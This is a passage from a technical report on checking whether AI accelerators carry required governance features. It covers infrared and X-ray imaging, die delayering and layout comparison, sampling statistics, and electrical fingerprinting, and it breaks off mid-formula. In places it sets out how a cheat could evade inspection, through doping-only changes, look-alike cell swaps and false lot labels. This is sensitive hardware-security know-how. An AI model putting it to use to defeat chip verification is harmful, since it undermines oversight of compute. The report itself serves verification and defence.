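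The image is dim. Huang estimates that at 1,000 nanometres the sensor has a tenth of its peak sensitivity and 0.3 millimetres of silicon passes a tenth of the light, so the signal is about a hundredth of what visible light would give. A brighter lamp and an exposure of several seconds make up for it.

Huang photographed a touchscreen controller 3.9 millimetres wide, already soldered to its circuit board, at 1.67 micrometres per pixel. He also photographed a processor 8 millimetres wide, made on a 55-nanometre process. Memory arrays and the drivers for external connections were easy to make out, and areas of logic differed in texture, but individual gates were too small to see. A typical gate on a 28-nanometre process is about 0.8 micrometres tall, and the wavelength of the light prevents much improvement in resolution. Huang expects that even on a process below 10 nanometres, an inspector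 could measure a memory array to within a few rows or columns.

Huang proposes to cover the smaller scales with a self-test. The chip would mix data from its normal operation into a checksum, so that a tampered chip would need a lot of extra circuitry to produce the right answers, which the camera would show. This works against someone who adds circuits, but someone who removes a governance feature could fill the empty space with useless transistors of a similar texture. To detect that, the self-test would have to exercise the feature itself. Huang also warns that an attacker could change only the doping, the trace impurities that make transistors work, and that neither infrared light nor the finest X-ray methods would reveal the change.

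A major advantage of the method is that the inspector can use it on site, which avoids the risk of someone swapping the chip on its way to or from a laboratory. But the back of the silicon has to be exposed, so the inspector would have to remove the metal lid if the package has one. If the package has only a stiffening ring, taking off the heat sink and cleaning the surface may be enough.

### Laboratory tomography below 100 nanometres

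Fonseca and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology used a scanning electron microscope as an X-ray source. Its electron beam strikes a thin layer of platinum on the sample and produces X-rays from a spot about 100 nanometres wide. The rays spread out through the circuit to a detector 256 millimetres away. Because the circuit is only about 10 micrometres from the spot, its shadow on the detector is enlarged 25,000 times.

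Fonseca and colleagues imaged a logic circuit made on a 130-nanometre process, which was new around 2001. They first ground the sample down to six circuit layers, 3.3 micrometres thick in total, and 8.6 micrometres of silicon. They then scanned an area of roughly 25 by 10 micrometres from seven angles and reconstructed a volume of about 1,200 cubic micrometres. The resolution was 75 to 80 nanometres, fine enough to see wires 160 nanometres wide clearly.

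Collecting the data took just over 10 hours. The same region had taken 210 hours with the previous detector, or about 240 by another figure in the paper. The new detector caught 40 billion X-ray photons, up from 1 billion. Fonseca and colleagues found that less than two hours of data would have given an equally sharp result. Computing the image took between an hour on a workstation and a day on a cluster, depending on how carefully they modelled the X-ray spot.

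This is much faster, but the chip no longer works afterwards. Szypryt, Bennett and colleagues (2022), in *Design of a 3000-pixel transition-edge sensor x-ray spectrometer for microcircuit tomography*, called an earlier version of the instrument non-destructive because they could repeat the measurement, but acknowledged that the chip stops working during preparation. The method is still destructive for a verifier who has promised to return the accelerator.

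### Synchrotron imaging

A synchrotron is a ring-shaped accelerator the size of a large building, in which electrons moving at nearly the speed of light give off intense X-rays. No X-ray lens focuses finely enough to show leading-edge circuits directly, so researchers use ptychography. They aim a coherent beam, whose waves stay in step, at a small spot on the chip and record the pattern the scattered waves form on a detector. Then they move the chip by less than the width of the beam and record another pattern, so that each point on the chip contributes to several. An algorithm then computes the structure that best fits all the patterns.

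Holler, Guizar-Sicairos and Raabe (2021), in *State-of-the-Art High-Resolution 3D X-ray Microscopy*, describe a single ptychographic image that covered 500 by 290 micrometres of a chip at a resolution of 40 nanometres and took 70 minutes. The researchers had etched the chip to a thickness of 10 micrometres to let more X-rays through, and the image merged all the wiring layers into one. Deng, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Nanoscale x-ray imaging of circuit features without wafer etching*, took a chip made on a 65-nanometre process out of its package and used more penetrating X-rays to image it through its full 300 micrometres of silicon. After polishing off 60 micrometres to remove scratches that spoiled the image, they could make out details smaller than 20 nanometres.

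Separating the wiring layers requires views from many directions. Levi, Aeppli and their colleagues first did this with a retail 22-nanometre Intel processor, cutting out a cylinder 10 micrometres wide and rotating it in the X-ray beam. A whole chip can't be imaged through a full rotation because it is flat. X-rays crossing a chip of thickness t at an angle α from the perpendicular pass through t/cos α of material, which soon becomes too much as the chip turns edge-on.

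*LamNI* (Holler, Odstrčil and colleagues, 2020) describes an instrument at the Swiss Light Source that avoids this by laminography. The chip rotates about an axis 61 degrees from the beam, so the rays always pass through about twice its thickness. *Three-Dimensional Chip Imaging* reports that in 2019 the team published images of a chip made on a 16-nanometre process, whose silicon they had first polished down to 20 micrometres. An overview of 300 by 300 micrometres at 500-nanometre resolution took 30 hours. A close-up of a region 40 micrometres across took 60 hours and reached 18.9 nanometres.

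*Chip Scan* (Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues, 2020) compared one wiring layer in the close-up with the design file and confirmed that the connections matched. The team then put false wiring into part of the file, and their software found the mismatch automatically. This experiment comes closest to what a verifier wants, although the false wiring was in the file and not in the silicon. The images are less reliable in the depth direction. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) notes that even 2,000 views leave some ambiguity between layers, because the tilted geometry always misses some of the information.

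The finest images come from an even smaller sample, less than 5 micrometres across, which was cut from a commercial AMD processor with an ion beam (eeNews Europe's *4nm 3D chip X-ray sets world record*). In 2024 Tomas Aidukas and colleagues, working at the same synchrotron, imaged it at a resolution of 4 nanometres. A slight wobble in the beam had been blurring long exposures, so they took many short exposures at each point, sorted them by the position of the beam and added together those that matched (the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*). Data collection took 40 hours (Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips*, 2024).

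The depth over which an image stays sharp shrinks with the square of the resolution as the resolution gets finer. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, report extending that depth at least tenfold. They say such methods are still too slow for large-scale inspection of microchips, and they are working on scans that use a chip's layered structure to collect data faster and with less radiation.

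A microscope with X-ray lenses is much quicker if a resolution of 50 nanometres is enough. *Nano-laminography with a transmission X-ray microscope* (2025) describes one at Argonne National Laboratory that images a flat chip in three dimensions in minutes. It covers about 43 by 32 micrometres at a time, and its images start to blur if the sample is thicker than about 50 micrometres.

### From a speck to a whole die

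A die of 800 square millimetres, close to the lithographic limit, has an area of 800 million square micrometres, so one view with 1-micrometre pixels has 800 million pixels. With 4-nanometre pixels, there are 62,500 pixels per square micrometre and 50 trillion in the view, which takes 100 terabytes at two bytes per pixel. The 2,000 views of a laminography scan would take 200 petabytes, not counting the raw diffraction patterns.

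Time is a worse problem than storage, as a comparison at the speeds of the actual experiments shows.

| Experiment | Resolution | Area imaged | Time | 800 square millimetres at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laminography, overview | 500 nm | 90,000 square micrometres | 30 hours | 30 years |
| Laboratory nano-tomography | 75–80 nm | About 250 square micrometres | 10 hours | About 3,700 years |
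| Laminography, close-up | 18.9 nm | About 1,260 square micrometres | 60 hours | About 4,400 years |
| Ptychographic tomography | 4 nm | Under 20 square micrometres | 40 hours | More than 180,000 years |

These were demonstrations, and the equipment has improved since. *High-speed X-ray ptychographic tomography* (Batey, Rau and Cipiccia, 2022) reports recording single views at up to 273 square micrometres a second, but one view of the whole die would still take 34 days at that rate. The Swiss Light Source has also had a major upgrade, and *Instrumentation for high-resolution 3D imaging via X-ray ptychography at the SLS* (Holler, 2026) describes new optics there designed for coherent imaging. Before the upgrade, Physics Today reported that it could in theory cut the time for the 4-nanometre image from 40 hours to one. A similar gain would cut the 4,400-year estimate based on the laminography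 close-up to about 110 years.

Levi and Aeppli expect better sources and optics to eventually raise the usable X-ray flux 10,000-fold, which would cut the close-up scan of a whole die to about five months. They calculate that an overview of one square centimetre at 250 nanometres would take less than 30 hours. USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits with a record 4nm* (2024) quotes Levi as seeing "no real barrier" to offering non-destructive reverse engineering of chips as a service, given a few upgrades. That may be right for selected regions, but imaging whole accelerators would also take a great deal of synchrotron time, even with the upgrades.

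Finer resolution requires many more photons. In Deng and colleagues' formula, the number of photons needed per pixel grows as 1/t², where t is the thickness of the feature. If the pixels shrink along with the feature, the number per unit area grows as 1/t⁴. Going from 20 nanometres to 4 therefore takes 5⁴, or 625, times as many photons per unit area. This scaling fits Levi and Aeppli's forecast that 10,000 times the flux would allow 2-nanometre images in less time than they needed for 19-nanometre ones.

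A verifier could save most of this effort by imaging only the region where the governance feature should be. That could show that the feature is present, but not whether the rest of the die contains a way around it. In an accelerator, the feature may also be in several dies. The 104 memory dies of an MI300X alone have a combined area of roughly 11,000 square millimetres, nearly 14 times that of the die in this example.

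### What stacking adds

Every experiment that resolved circuits used a single die, or part of one, outside its package. An X-ray image taken from above a 3D package superimposes the wiring of every die in the beam's path, which under one corner of an HBM stack means thirteen dies plus the interposer. Deng and colleagues had a mild form of this problem with a single chip, whose image included fringes from features at other depths. *Multislice imaging of integrated circuits by X-ray ptychography* describes an attempt to separate the images of two circuits stacked 1.4 micrometres apart by calculating how the X-rays spread between them. The scan covered only about 3 by 3 micrometres, and the silicon beneath the circuits was 20 to 30 micrometres thick.

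Thickness is the more basic obstacle. At 10 kiloelectronvolts, the energy Deng and colleagues used, about 37 per cent of X-rays pass through each 127 micrometres of silicon. From directly above, about 0.2 per cent would pass through a 700-micrometre die on a 100-micrometre interposer. At the 61-degree tilt of the Swiss instrument, only about two photons in a million would get through, before any losses in solder, copper or the substrate. A copper lid would stop the rest, because copper absorbs most X-rays of this energy within about 5 micrometres. Nearly half of the 100-kiloelectronvolt X-rays from a laboratory CT scanner can pass through 2 millimetres of copper, but at such energies fine wiring barely shows in the image.

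Hybrid bonding removes the boundary that several methods rely on. The two dies meet oxide to oxide, with no resin or air between them, so an acoustic image can show a failed bond but barely shows a good one, which produces almost no echo. The bond also contains no solder that would show up on CT. A CT scan at sub-micrometre resolution might show the grid of copper pads, but only over about a millimetre at a time. If memory makers replace the microbumps in their stacks with hybrid bonds, the layers will also be harder to count.

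The main threat to infrared imaging is the backside power wiring of the newest processes, which reflects the light before it reaches the transistors. Stacking has a similar effect even without such wiring, because the metal in the upper die hides whatever is below. In an MI300X, infrared light from above could reach the compute dies but not the I/O dies beneath them.

The industry has the same difficulties when it looks for faults. *Failure Analysis in Transition* (2026), a survey of specialists who investigate failed chips, lists backside power networks and hybrid-bonded interfaces among the hard-to-reach areas. 72 per cent of respondents most wanted progress in non-destructive methods, and 28 per cent in destructive ones.

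One newer method measures magnetic fields, which pass easily through silicon and resin. Bisgin, Garsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Diamond Microscopy for Non-Destructive Failure Analysis*, used a diamond sensor to map currents in packaged iPhone processors and traced a short circuit to a small component on the underside. The map loses detail with distance from the sensor, so a circuit under several hundred micrometres of silicon would appear as little more than a blur.

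Radiation from imaging could also damage an accelerator that has to work afterwards. Deng and colleagues exposed their chip to 2,600 photons per square nanometre, a dose of roughly 14 million grays (joules per kilogram) where the beam enters the silicon. Commercial chips often start to fail at doses thousands of times lower. It therefore seems doubtful that chips will still work after imaging at this dose, though Deng and colleagues hope they will. Memory may be especially vulnerable, because each cell stores its bit as a small charge, and radiation damage can make the charge leak away faster. Laboratory CT gives a far smaller dose, but before scanning working accelerators, a verifier would still have to agree a dose limit with their owners and test the memory of a few scanned units.

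### Scanning a whole accelerator in 2026

Laboratory CT is the best general method for inspecting an MI300X that must be returned to its owner in working order. Inspectors can use it to count the logic dies, the memory stacks and the layers in each stack, measure outlines, and compare the positions of bumps and vias with those in a reference unit. If a coarse scan takes an hour, about 115 scanners running day and night could cover a million accelerators a year, so a large inspectorate could scan every unit.

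How much imaging can verify depends on where the feature is. CT would expose a security chiplet that is missing or the wrong size, but not a second version of the I/O die with the same outline, bumps and vias. Infrared light cannot reach that die, or the base die beneath the memory dies in each stack. Imaging would also miss monitoring circuits in an active interposer, since the 0.7-micrometre scan of the P100 failed to resolve even the wiring of a passive one.

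A feature in the compute dies is slightly easier to check if those dies have no backside power wiring. An inspector with an infrared camera could confirm that the approved die's memory arrays and large blocks are all there. But one of Petrie's security blocks would cover only about 10 to 15 pixels in each direction, probably too few to tell it from ordinary logic.

CT could also help the verifier choose which units to take apart. If scans of a thousand accelerators fall into two groups with slightly different vias, the verifier can open a few from each group instead of drawing at random. Infrared images could serve the same purpose. They could probably have separated Huawei's TSMC-made Ascend dies from any made by another foundry, because different processes produce memory arrays of different sizes.

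Designers could make imaging much more informative by planning for it. Yahyaei and colleagues propose choosing the spacing, thickness and materials of a package partly so that X-rays can inspect it. Huang suggests combining infrared inspection with self-tests for the chips that most need to be trustworthy. The designer of a security chiplet could follow both suggestions. They could use an older process without backside wiring and leave the chiplet's polished back exposed, with no other die on top. An inspector could then remove the heat sink, photograph the chiplet in a few seconds and compare its larger blocks with the published design.

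## Taking sample packages apart

An approved I/O die and a second version with the same outline and bumps look the same in X-ray and infrared images. A laboratory can tell them apart with an electron microscope, which resolves single transistors and wires, but it has to destroy the package to do so. This test is therefore limited to a sample of the accelerators, and how far the result applies to the rest depends on how the verifier chose the sample.

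### Reaching the dies

The laboratory first records what it can without cutting, usually including a CT scan that shows where the dies and joints are. Then it removes the lid and the moulding compound. According to *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 papers on recovering circuits from finished hardware, laboratories can mill off the metal lid of a multi-die package and mostly use acid to remove plastic.

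Acid is a poor choice for opening an accelerator package because it often corrodes the microbumps, bond pads and substrate. In *Physical Security Assessment of Advanced Packaging Structures*, Biswas, Varshney and colleagues instead used a narrow beam of oxygen plasma to remove the moulding compound from an Nvidia Tesla P100. The plasma breaks down the resin but leaves its mineral filler behind, so they alternated it with ultrasonic cleaning. This exposed the tops of the dies and the interposer in the gap between the processor and the memory. The plasma could not reach far enough into the narrow space beneath the dies to expose the microbumps.

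If the dies are soldered on, the laboratory can heat the package and lift them off, or grind the interposer away from below. Nothing has to work afterwards, so the laboratory has more freedom than a workshop that wants to resell the memory. But Zhang, drawing on experience at Nvidia, writes in *Die-Level Post-Isolation Domain Technical Summary* that it is difficult to prepare one die in a complex package without damaging the other parts. The laboratory should not count on getting all 12 logic dies and eight memory stacks out of a single MI300X intact.

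Before removing any circuit layers, laboratories often destroy one copy to make a cross-section. They cut it from top to bottom, polish the cut face and photograph it to determine the material and thickness of every layer. The microscope maker ZEISS notes that packages for AI can be 80 millimetres across or more. It describes an instrument that combines a pulsed laser, an ion beam and an electron microscope to reach joints buried inside them. The laser quickly cuts through most of the material, and the ion beam then polishes the spot of interest.

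### A memory stack from an Nvidia B300

For *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300*, TechInsights took apart a server with Nvidia's current Blackwell Ultra accelerators, removed a stack of Micron's HBM3E memory and examined it with X-rays, cross-sections, delayering and electron microscopy. It found 12 memory dies of 24 gigabits each on a logic base die, for a total of 36 gigabytes, and identified the generation of Micron's manufacturing process. It also measured the spacing of the joints and the density of the through-silicon vias, and analysed the bonding materials, the resin between the dies and how Micron had cut the dies from the wafer.

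These details would be very useful for recognising a supplier. Two memory companies can meet the same electrical standard with different via patterns, resins and cutting methods, and a false value in a base die's register cannot change any of them. This was the first Micron HBM that TechInsights had analysed, and its physical description can now be compared with those of SK Hynix and Samsung stacks.

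However, the analysis covers the packaging and connections and does not compare the base die's circuits with a declared design. If Micron made one base die with a governance feature and another without it, both could have the same vias, resin and cut edges. The result also applies to only one stack, and a B300 has eight, so the verifier would have to examine the others or have some reason to believe they match.

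### Removing the layers

To compare circuits, the laboratory must uncover them one layer at a time. It can start from the wiring and work towards the transistors, or thin the silicon from the back and reach the transistors first. In *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits*, DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues (2025) favour starting from the back for advanced chips, partly because the wiring layers nearest the transistors are extremely thin and uniform.

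The analysts first grind the silicon down to less than 5 micrometres. An electron microscope can then show how the manufacturer doped each region, which helps to tell the two types of transistor apart. Next, xenon difluoride gas eats away the remaining silicon and stops at the oxide that separates the transistors. The gas destroys the transistors, but the shapes of the oxide around them survive. An argon ion beam, assisted by a reactive gas, then strips the wiring. Each material gives off its own ultraviolet light under the beam, so the operator can see when one layer ends and the next begins.

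The main difficulty is keeping the surface flat. Kovac (2023), describing a German laboratory's work on processes down to 7 nanometres, says the layers are some tens of nanometres thick and must be removed evenly across several millimetres. If one corner of a die erodes slightly faster, the laboratory photographs two different layers at once or permanently loses part of one. Karadağ and colleagues conclude from the literature that a perfect reconstruction requires several copies of the same chip.

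The microscope photographs each layer in small overlapping tiles. Software joins the tiles into one picture, lines up the pictures of successive layers, and picks out the wires, the vias between them and the transistors. From these it can reconstruct a list of logic gates and their connections. People still have to correct the result by hand because dust, residue and uneven brightness cause errors.

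### When the dies are hybrid-bonded

A laboratory cannot cleanly separate hybrid-bonded dies, so it has to treat the compute dies of an MI300X and the I/O die beneath them as one thick die. It can thin the compute dies from above, photograph their transistors and wiring, continue down to the copper pads of the bond, and then start on the I/O die.

Every error in removing one layer affects the layers below it. Two compute dies and the filler between them cover each I/O die, and these areas erode at different rates, so the surface is likely to be uneven by the time the operator reaches the I/O die. If the dies were soldered together, the operator could see where one ended by the change of material, but at a hybrid bond only the copper pads mark the boundary. The laboratory would probably need a cross-section of another copy of the package to know how deep to go.

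The laboratory can avoid some of this by working from below. Only microbumps attach the I/O dies to the interposer, so the laboratory can remove the interposer and work upwards into the I/O die while the compute dies serve as support. The same approach suits a memory stack, because the base die is at the bottom. A verifier checking only a feature in the base die need not touch the 12 memory dies above it, even if memory makers later join them by hybrid bonding.

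If the feature is in both layers of a bonded pair, it may be safest to use two packages. The verifier would grind away the compute dies of one to study its I/O dies, and study the compute dies of the other. This doubles the number of packages needed, and the verifier never confirms both layers in the same package.

### How well layout comparison works

The best controlled test of this comparison is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023). It used four real chips, made on 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes, with 3.41 million standard cells in total. A standard cell is a small ready-made circuit, such as a logic gate, which a designer places many thousands of times. A "red team" created ten discrepancies between each chip and its design file. In four places, the chip had a working cell where the file had only filler, and in six it had a different cell from the one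 in the file. A "blue team" then had to find the discrepancies.

The blue team milled open each package, etched away the silicon from the back and photographed the transistor layer. Its software matched the image to the design file, cropped out each cell and compared it with a reference image of the cell type specified in the design. The software looked for added cells by checking for vias, which working cells have but filler does not.

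The blue team found all 16 added cells and 21 of the 24 replaced ones. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, which also had the most false alarms. Noisier pictures or cells that look more alike on a finer process could explain this.

In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), three of whom had worked on the original study, used the same pictures to find out which cells had been replaced. For each type of cell, they lined up 50 copies and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them, which removed nearly all the noise. They then checked whether each cell matched another type better than the one named in the design file, and found all 24 replaced cells.

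| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells in the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined (square millimetres) | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Microscope time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Replaced cells found, Puschner and colleagues | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms, Puschner and colleagues | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Replaced cells found, Dorschel and colleagues | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
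| False alarms, Dorschel and colleagues | 30 | Over 5,000 | 16 | 91 |

The false alarms at 65 nanometres came mostly from bright specks that the software misclassified as vias. Dorschel and colleagues suggest using both methods together, since they fail for different reasons.

More worryingly, they found that some cells with different functions have exactly the same pattern of vias. There were five such pairs at 28 nanometres and one each at 90 and 40. Most are opposites, such as a gate that passes a signal on and one that inverts it. The red team happened not to choose any of these pairs. Sharper pictures of the same layer would not help much, and for some pairs even the lowest wiring layer may look nearly identical. To show the risk, Dorschel and colleagues changed two cells in a 28-nanometre layout of a small processor so that it gave every program full privileges, though they never had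 the altered processor made. A licensing circuit also ends in a yes-or-no decision, so an equally small change might disable it.

A designer can largely remove this risk by leaving out the look-alike cells. When Dorschel and colleagues excluded nine cell types from the 28-nanometre design, its area grew by 0.013 per cent and its power consumption by 0.022 per cent. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but no cell in the approved design would look like it. A rule could reasonably require designers to exclude look-alike cells from any die that carries a governance feature.

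The comparison detects ordinary die substitution much more reliably than the three misses suggest. A die without the feature would differ from the approved layout in thousands of cells rather than one. Petrie's security block alone needs about 9,000 logic gates, and a laboratory that overlooked half of the changes would still find the rest. But both studies looked only at the transistor layer. If someone disconnected the feature by changing the wiring, every cell would still be in place, so the laboratory would also have to strip and compare the wiring layers.

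The design file also has to be right. Puschner and colleagues trust the designer and suspect the foundry or whoever transports the files and wafers. If the designer is the suspect, a match shows only that the die follows the declared design, and the verifier needs a separate audit to know that this design contains a working feature. A verifier without the file could compare the sampled dies with one another. This would expose a second version in the sample, but not a feature missing from every die.

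### From 28 nanometres to a current accelerator

Nobody has published a comparable count of detected and missed changes for the processes that current accelerators use. Dorschel and colleagues reused the 2023 pictures. Karadağ and colleagues found only four papers on recovering circuits from chips with FinFETs, the fin-shaped transistors that manufacturers adopted at around 22 nanometres, and none on the gate-all-around transistors now replacing them. Of the 30 projects that had published their tools or data, they could reproduce the main results of only seven. The work at 10 and 7 nanometres shows that laboratories can uncover the layers of newer chips, but not how many hidden changes they would miss. Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to become harder to tell apart as processes shrink.

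Time is another obstacle. Imaging 0.96 square millimetres of the 28-nanometre chip took 36 hours. At that rate, one layer of a 115-square-millimetre compute die would take about 4,300 hours, or six months, and a 5-nanometre die would take longer because it needs finer images. Microscopes that scan with many beams at once would be much faster. False alarms also increase with area. The 28-nanometre chip produced 91, so the larger die would produce about 11,000 at the same rate. A person spending ten seconds on each could check them in about 30 hours.

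If a verifier only needs to know which of two known versions a die is, the work goes much faster, because it is enough to examine one layer of the region where the versions differ. If that region covers a square millimetre, the microscope work takes a day or two. It therefore makes sense to compare a few dies completely and check only that region in the rest, although the quick check would miss a change anywhere else on the die.

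### How many packages to open

If a verifier draws each unit for examination with probability p, and n units have been altered, all the altered units escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of drawing at least one is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Aarne and Petrie give this formula in a footnote but mislabel it as the chance of drawing none. At their suggested rate of one in a thousand, the chance of drawing at least one altered unit is 63 per cent if 1,000 have been altered and 95 per cent if about 3,000 have.

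This assumes that the laboratory recognises every altered unit it receives. If it recognises only half of them, the effective rate falls to one in two thousand, and it takes about 2,000 altered units to give a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. Aarne and Petrie suggest imaging only some of the sampled chips in detail to save money. If one in ten were imaged, the chance of catching at least one of 1,000 units with an alteration that only imaging can reveal would be less than 10 per cent.

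The same problem is worse for a package with many dies. In a production run of a million accelerators, a sample of one in a thousand is 1,000 packages. Checking a square millimetre on each package's 12 logic dies, at 36 hours per die, would take 432,000 microscope hours, or about 50 microscopes running for a year. Checking one randomly chosen die per package would need only four or five microscopes, but if each altered package has just one altered die, the laboratory would pick that die only one time in 12. The chance of detecting any given altered package would fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 12,000. A 63 per cent chance of finding at least one would then require about 12,000 altered packages in the run, and a 95 per cent chance about 36,000. With 1,000 altered packages, the chance would be only 8 per cent.

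For a large production run, the number of packages the verifier must open depends on the share that is altered and hardly at all on the size of the run.

| Share of packages altered | Packages to open for a 95% chance, all 12 dies checked | Packages to open, one random die of 12 checked |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 360 |
| 2% | 150 | 1,800 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 36,000 |

The last column assumes the worst case. A verifier who knows where the feature is can check fewer dies. If the feature is in the four I/O dies, and an accelerator can run without it only when all four are altered, then checking any one of them is enough and the middle column applies.

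If the feature is in the compute dies, however, a cheat could replace only one of the eight in each package and gain the same computing power by altering eight times as many packages. A laboratory that checks one random compute die per package would detect only an eighth of the altered packages it samples, but it would on average sample eight times as many of them, so the two effects cancel. If it samples one package in a thousand, its chance of detecting at least one altered package is 63 per cent whether the cheat alters 1,000 packages completely or 8,000 by one die each.

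If a verifier opens 1,000 packages out of a million, checks every relevant die and finds no alterations, up to about 3,000 packages could still be altered, at the 95 per cent confidence level. That is enough for a substantial data centre. To lower that limit to 300, the verifier would have to open about 10,000 packages, worth $300 million at $30,000 each.

### Sampling by lot and supplier

A verifier can learn more from the same number of packages by dividing production into groups and sampling each one (stratified sampling). Assembly lots are natural groups, because someone who brings in a wafer of unapproved dies will probably use it up in one or a few lots.

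Suppose a million packages come in 1,000 lots of 1,000, and a cheat alters one whole lot. A simple random sample of 1,000 packages has a 63 per cent chance of including an altered one. If the verifier instead draws one package at random from every lot, the sample is certain to include one. If the cheat alters half of each of two lots, the chance is 75 per cent, and if the cheat alters one package in every lot, it is again 63 per cent. When lots are equal in size and the verifier draws the same number from each, this method is never worse for the verifier than a simple random sample. To keep the chance as low as it would be with a simple random sample, the cheat has to spread the altered packages over the whole of production, which involves more shifts, more records and more people.

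Supplier combinations need separate attention because some are rare. Three memory suppliers and a few die revisions can produce 36 legitimate versions of an accelerator. If one version accounts for only 500 packages in a million, a simple random sample of 1,000 has about a 61 per cent chance of containing none of them. The verifier could instead open 30 packages of each version, 1,080 in all, which would give a 96 per cent chance of finding an alteration that affects a tenth of any one version. Thirty packages are far too few for a version with hundreds of thousands of units, so the verifier would also have to draw from every lot.

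These figures hold only if the verifier chooses at random from a complete list. If the assembler leaves a package off the list, the verifier cannot select it, however large the sample. If the assembler learns the choice in advance, it can build those packages correctly, and if it handles them afterwards, it can swap them. The assembler should therefore hand over a signed list of each package's serial number, lot and parts before the draw. The verifier would then choose packages using random numbers that neither side could predict or influence, and collect and seal them itself. Some should come from data centres already in operation, in case the producer sent altered units straight to a favoured customer.

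The assembler also supplies the labels that define the groups. If the verifier draws the same proportion from every group, false lot records remove the benefit of stratifying, but the sample is still a valid random one. If the verifier samples some groups more heavily, the assembler can hide altered packages by labelling them as the most common version, where each package is least likely to be selected. CT scans could expose some of these false labels.

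## Detecting a changed die by its electrical effects

An electrical measurement, unlike a teardown, leaves the accelerator working, so a verifier could measure every unit, including those already in data centres. The dies in a package draw current from a shared power network, a mesh of metal running from the circuit board through the substrate and interposer into each die. They also send signals to one another over the interposer's wires. Replacing a die changes the load on the power network and also changes the transistors at the ends of those wires. A die that the verifier trusts can measure both effects from inside the package.

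### Timing the signals between dies

Two dies made from the same masks always differ slightly. A transistor on one may switch a few picoseconds (trillionths of a second) faster than its counterpart on the other. A physically unclonable function, or PUF, is a circuit that turns this random manufacturing variation into an identifier or key. Nobody chooses the value, and the factory could not deliberately reproduce it. Strong PUFs accept a huge number of inputs and give a different output for each, while weak PUFs give one fixed set of values, like a serial number. With either kind, someone must first record the genuine device's output, a step called enrolment, so that later readings can be compared with it.

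Deric and Holcomb (2022), in *Know Time to Die*, made a weak PUF out of the wires between dies. They used AMD's VU9P, a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), which is a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure. It has three logic dies side by side on a passive interposer, with 17,280 wires crossing each boundary between adjacent dies. They measured 288 of these wires.

The trusted die starts a measurement by signalling its neighbour to send a known pattern of ones and zeros. It samples each incoming bit at a moment set by its own clock, then shifts the clock by about 14 picoseconds and repeats the test. If it samples too early, a change from zero to one has not yet arrived, and it reads a zero. The wire's delay is the clock shift at which the die misses exactly half of these changes. No single step gives exactly half, so Deric and Holcomb interpolate between steps, which gives a resolution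 much finer than 14 picoseconds. In one typical run, the delays averaged 673 picoseconds.

These raw delays also depend on the clock wiring and the temperature. Deric and Holcomb therefore grouped the wires into 144 pairs, with both wires in a pair on the same branch of the clock, and subtracted one delay in each pair from the other. Most disturbances affect both wires and cancel out. To compare two recordings, they added up the absolute changes in the 144 differences.

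Deric and Holcomb tested 20 physically different FPGAs in Amazon's cloud, 100 times each. Two recordings from the same FPGA differed by 68 picoseconds on average and 124 at most, while recordings from different FPGAs differed by 848 on average and at least 686. They fitted normal curves to these figures and calculated a negligible error rate, but 20 devices are too few to show how the extreme tails behave.

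They compared whole FPGAs, so the sending die, the receiving die and the interposer all differed. If someone replaced only the sending die, the fingerprint would change less, because the other two would contribute the same as before. A rough calculation suggests it would still change enough to detect. If the sending die caused only a tenth of the variance, the average difference after a swap would be about 848 × √0.1, or 270 picoseconds, which is still more than twice the largest difference between recordings of the same FPGA.

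However, the fingerprint would change just as much if someone replaced the die with another of the same approved design, because it identifies an individual die and contains no information about that die's circuits. A verifier can use a match to confirm that the neighbouring die is the one present at enrolment, but cannot conclude from a mismatch that the new die lacks the governance feature.

Later work supports using delays to identify individual devices. *PhasePrint* (2025) told 300 cloud FPGAs apart by their internal delays with more than 99 per cent accuracy, although its classifier only had to choose among devices it had been trained on. *InterPUF* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2026) puts the delay measurement in a reconfigurable interposer, which then serves as the root of trust in place of one of the dies. This could suit a package whose interposer comes from an independent foundry.

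Accelerators may already have much of the necessary hardware. The receivers in common die-to-die interfaces have adjustable delays for sampling each bit near its centre, and Deric and Holcomb expect their method could use these delays with little effort. But designers do not normally let users control the delays, so the accelerator company would have to build in the measurement or give the verifier access to them.

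### Sensing the shared power network

Timing works only between directly connected dies. The power network also reaches dies without a direct connection, and its behaviour depends partly on which circuits are attached to it. When a circuit suddenly draws more current, the supply voltage dips. The network's impedance is the ratio of the voltage change to the current change, and it varies with the frequency at which the current changes. At low frequencies it depends mostly on the voltage regulator and the large capacitors on the circuit board. At hundreds of megahertz, the interposer and the dies matter most. Every transistor and wire acts as a tiny capacitor, so adding, removing or moving circuits alters the impedance slightly, even if those circuits are idle.

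*ChipletQuake* (Monfared, Safa and Tajik, 2025) uses one die to measure the power network that the dies share. The die contains chains of simple logic gates that do nothing but consume power. It switches them on and off at a chosen frequency, which makes the voltage ripple throughout the network. Sensors on the same die measure the ripple by sending a signal down a line of delay elements and recording how far it gets in a fixed time. A lower voltage slows the signal and shortens that distance. The die repeats this at a series of frequencies to produce a profile of the network, and the verifier compares it with a stored profile from a part known to be good.

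The readings are noisy, so Monfared and colleagues took 500 or 1,000 recordings (traces) of each design and compared them using Welch's t-test. At each frequency, the test computes

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

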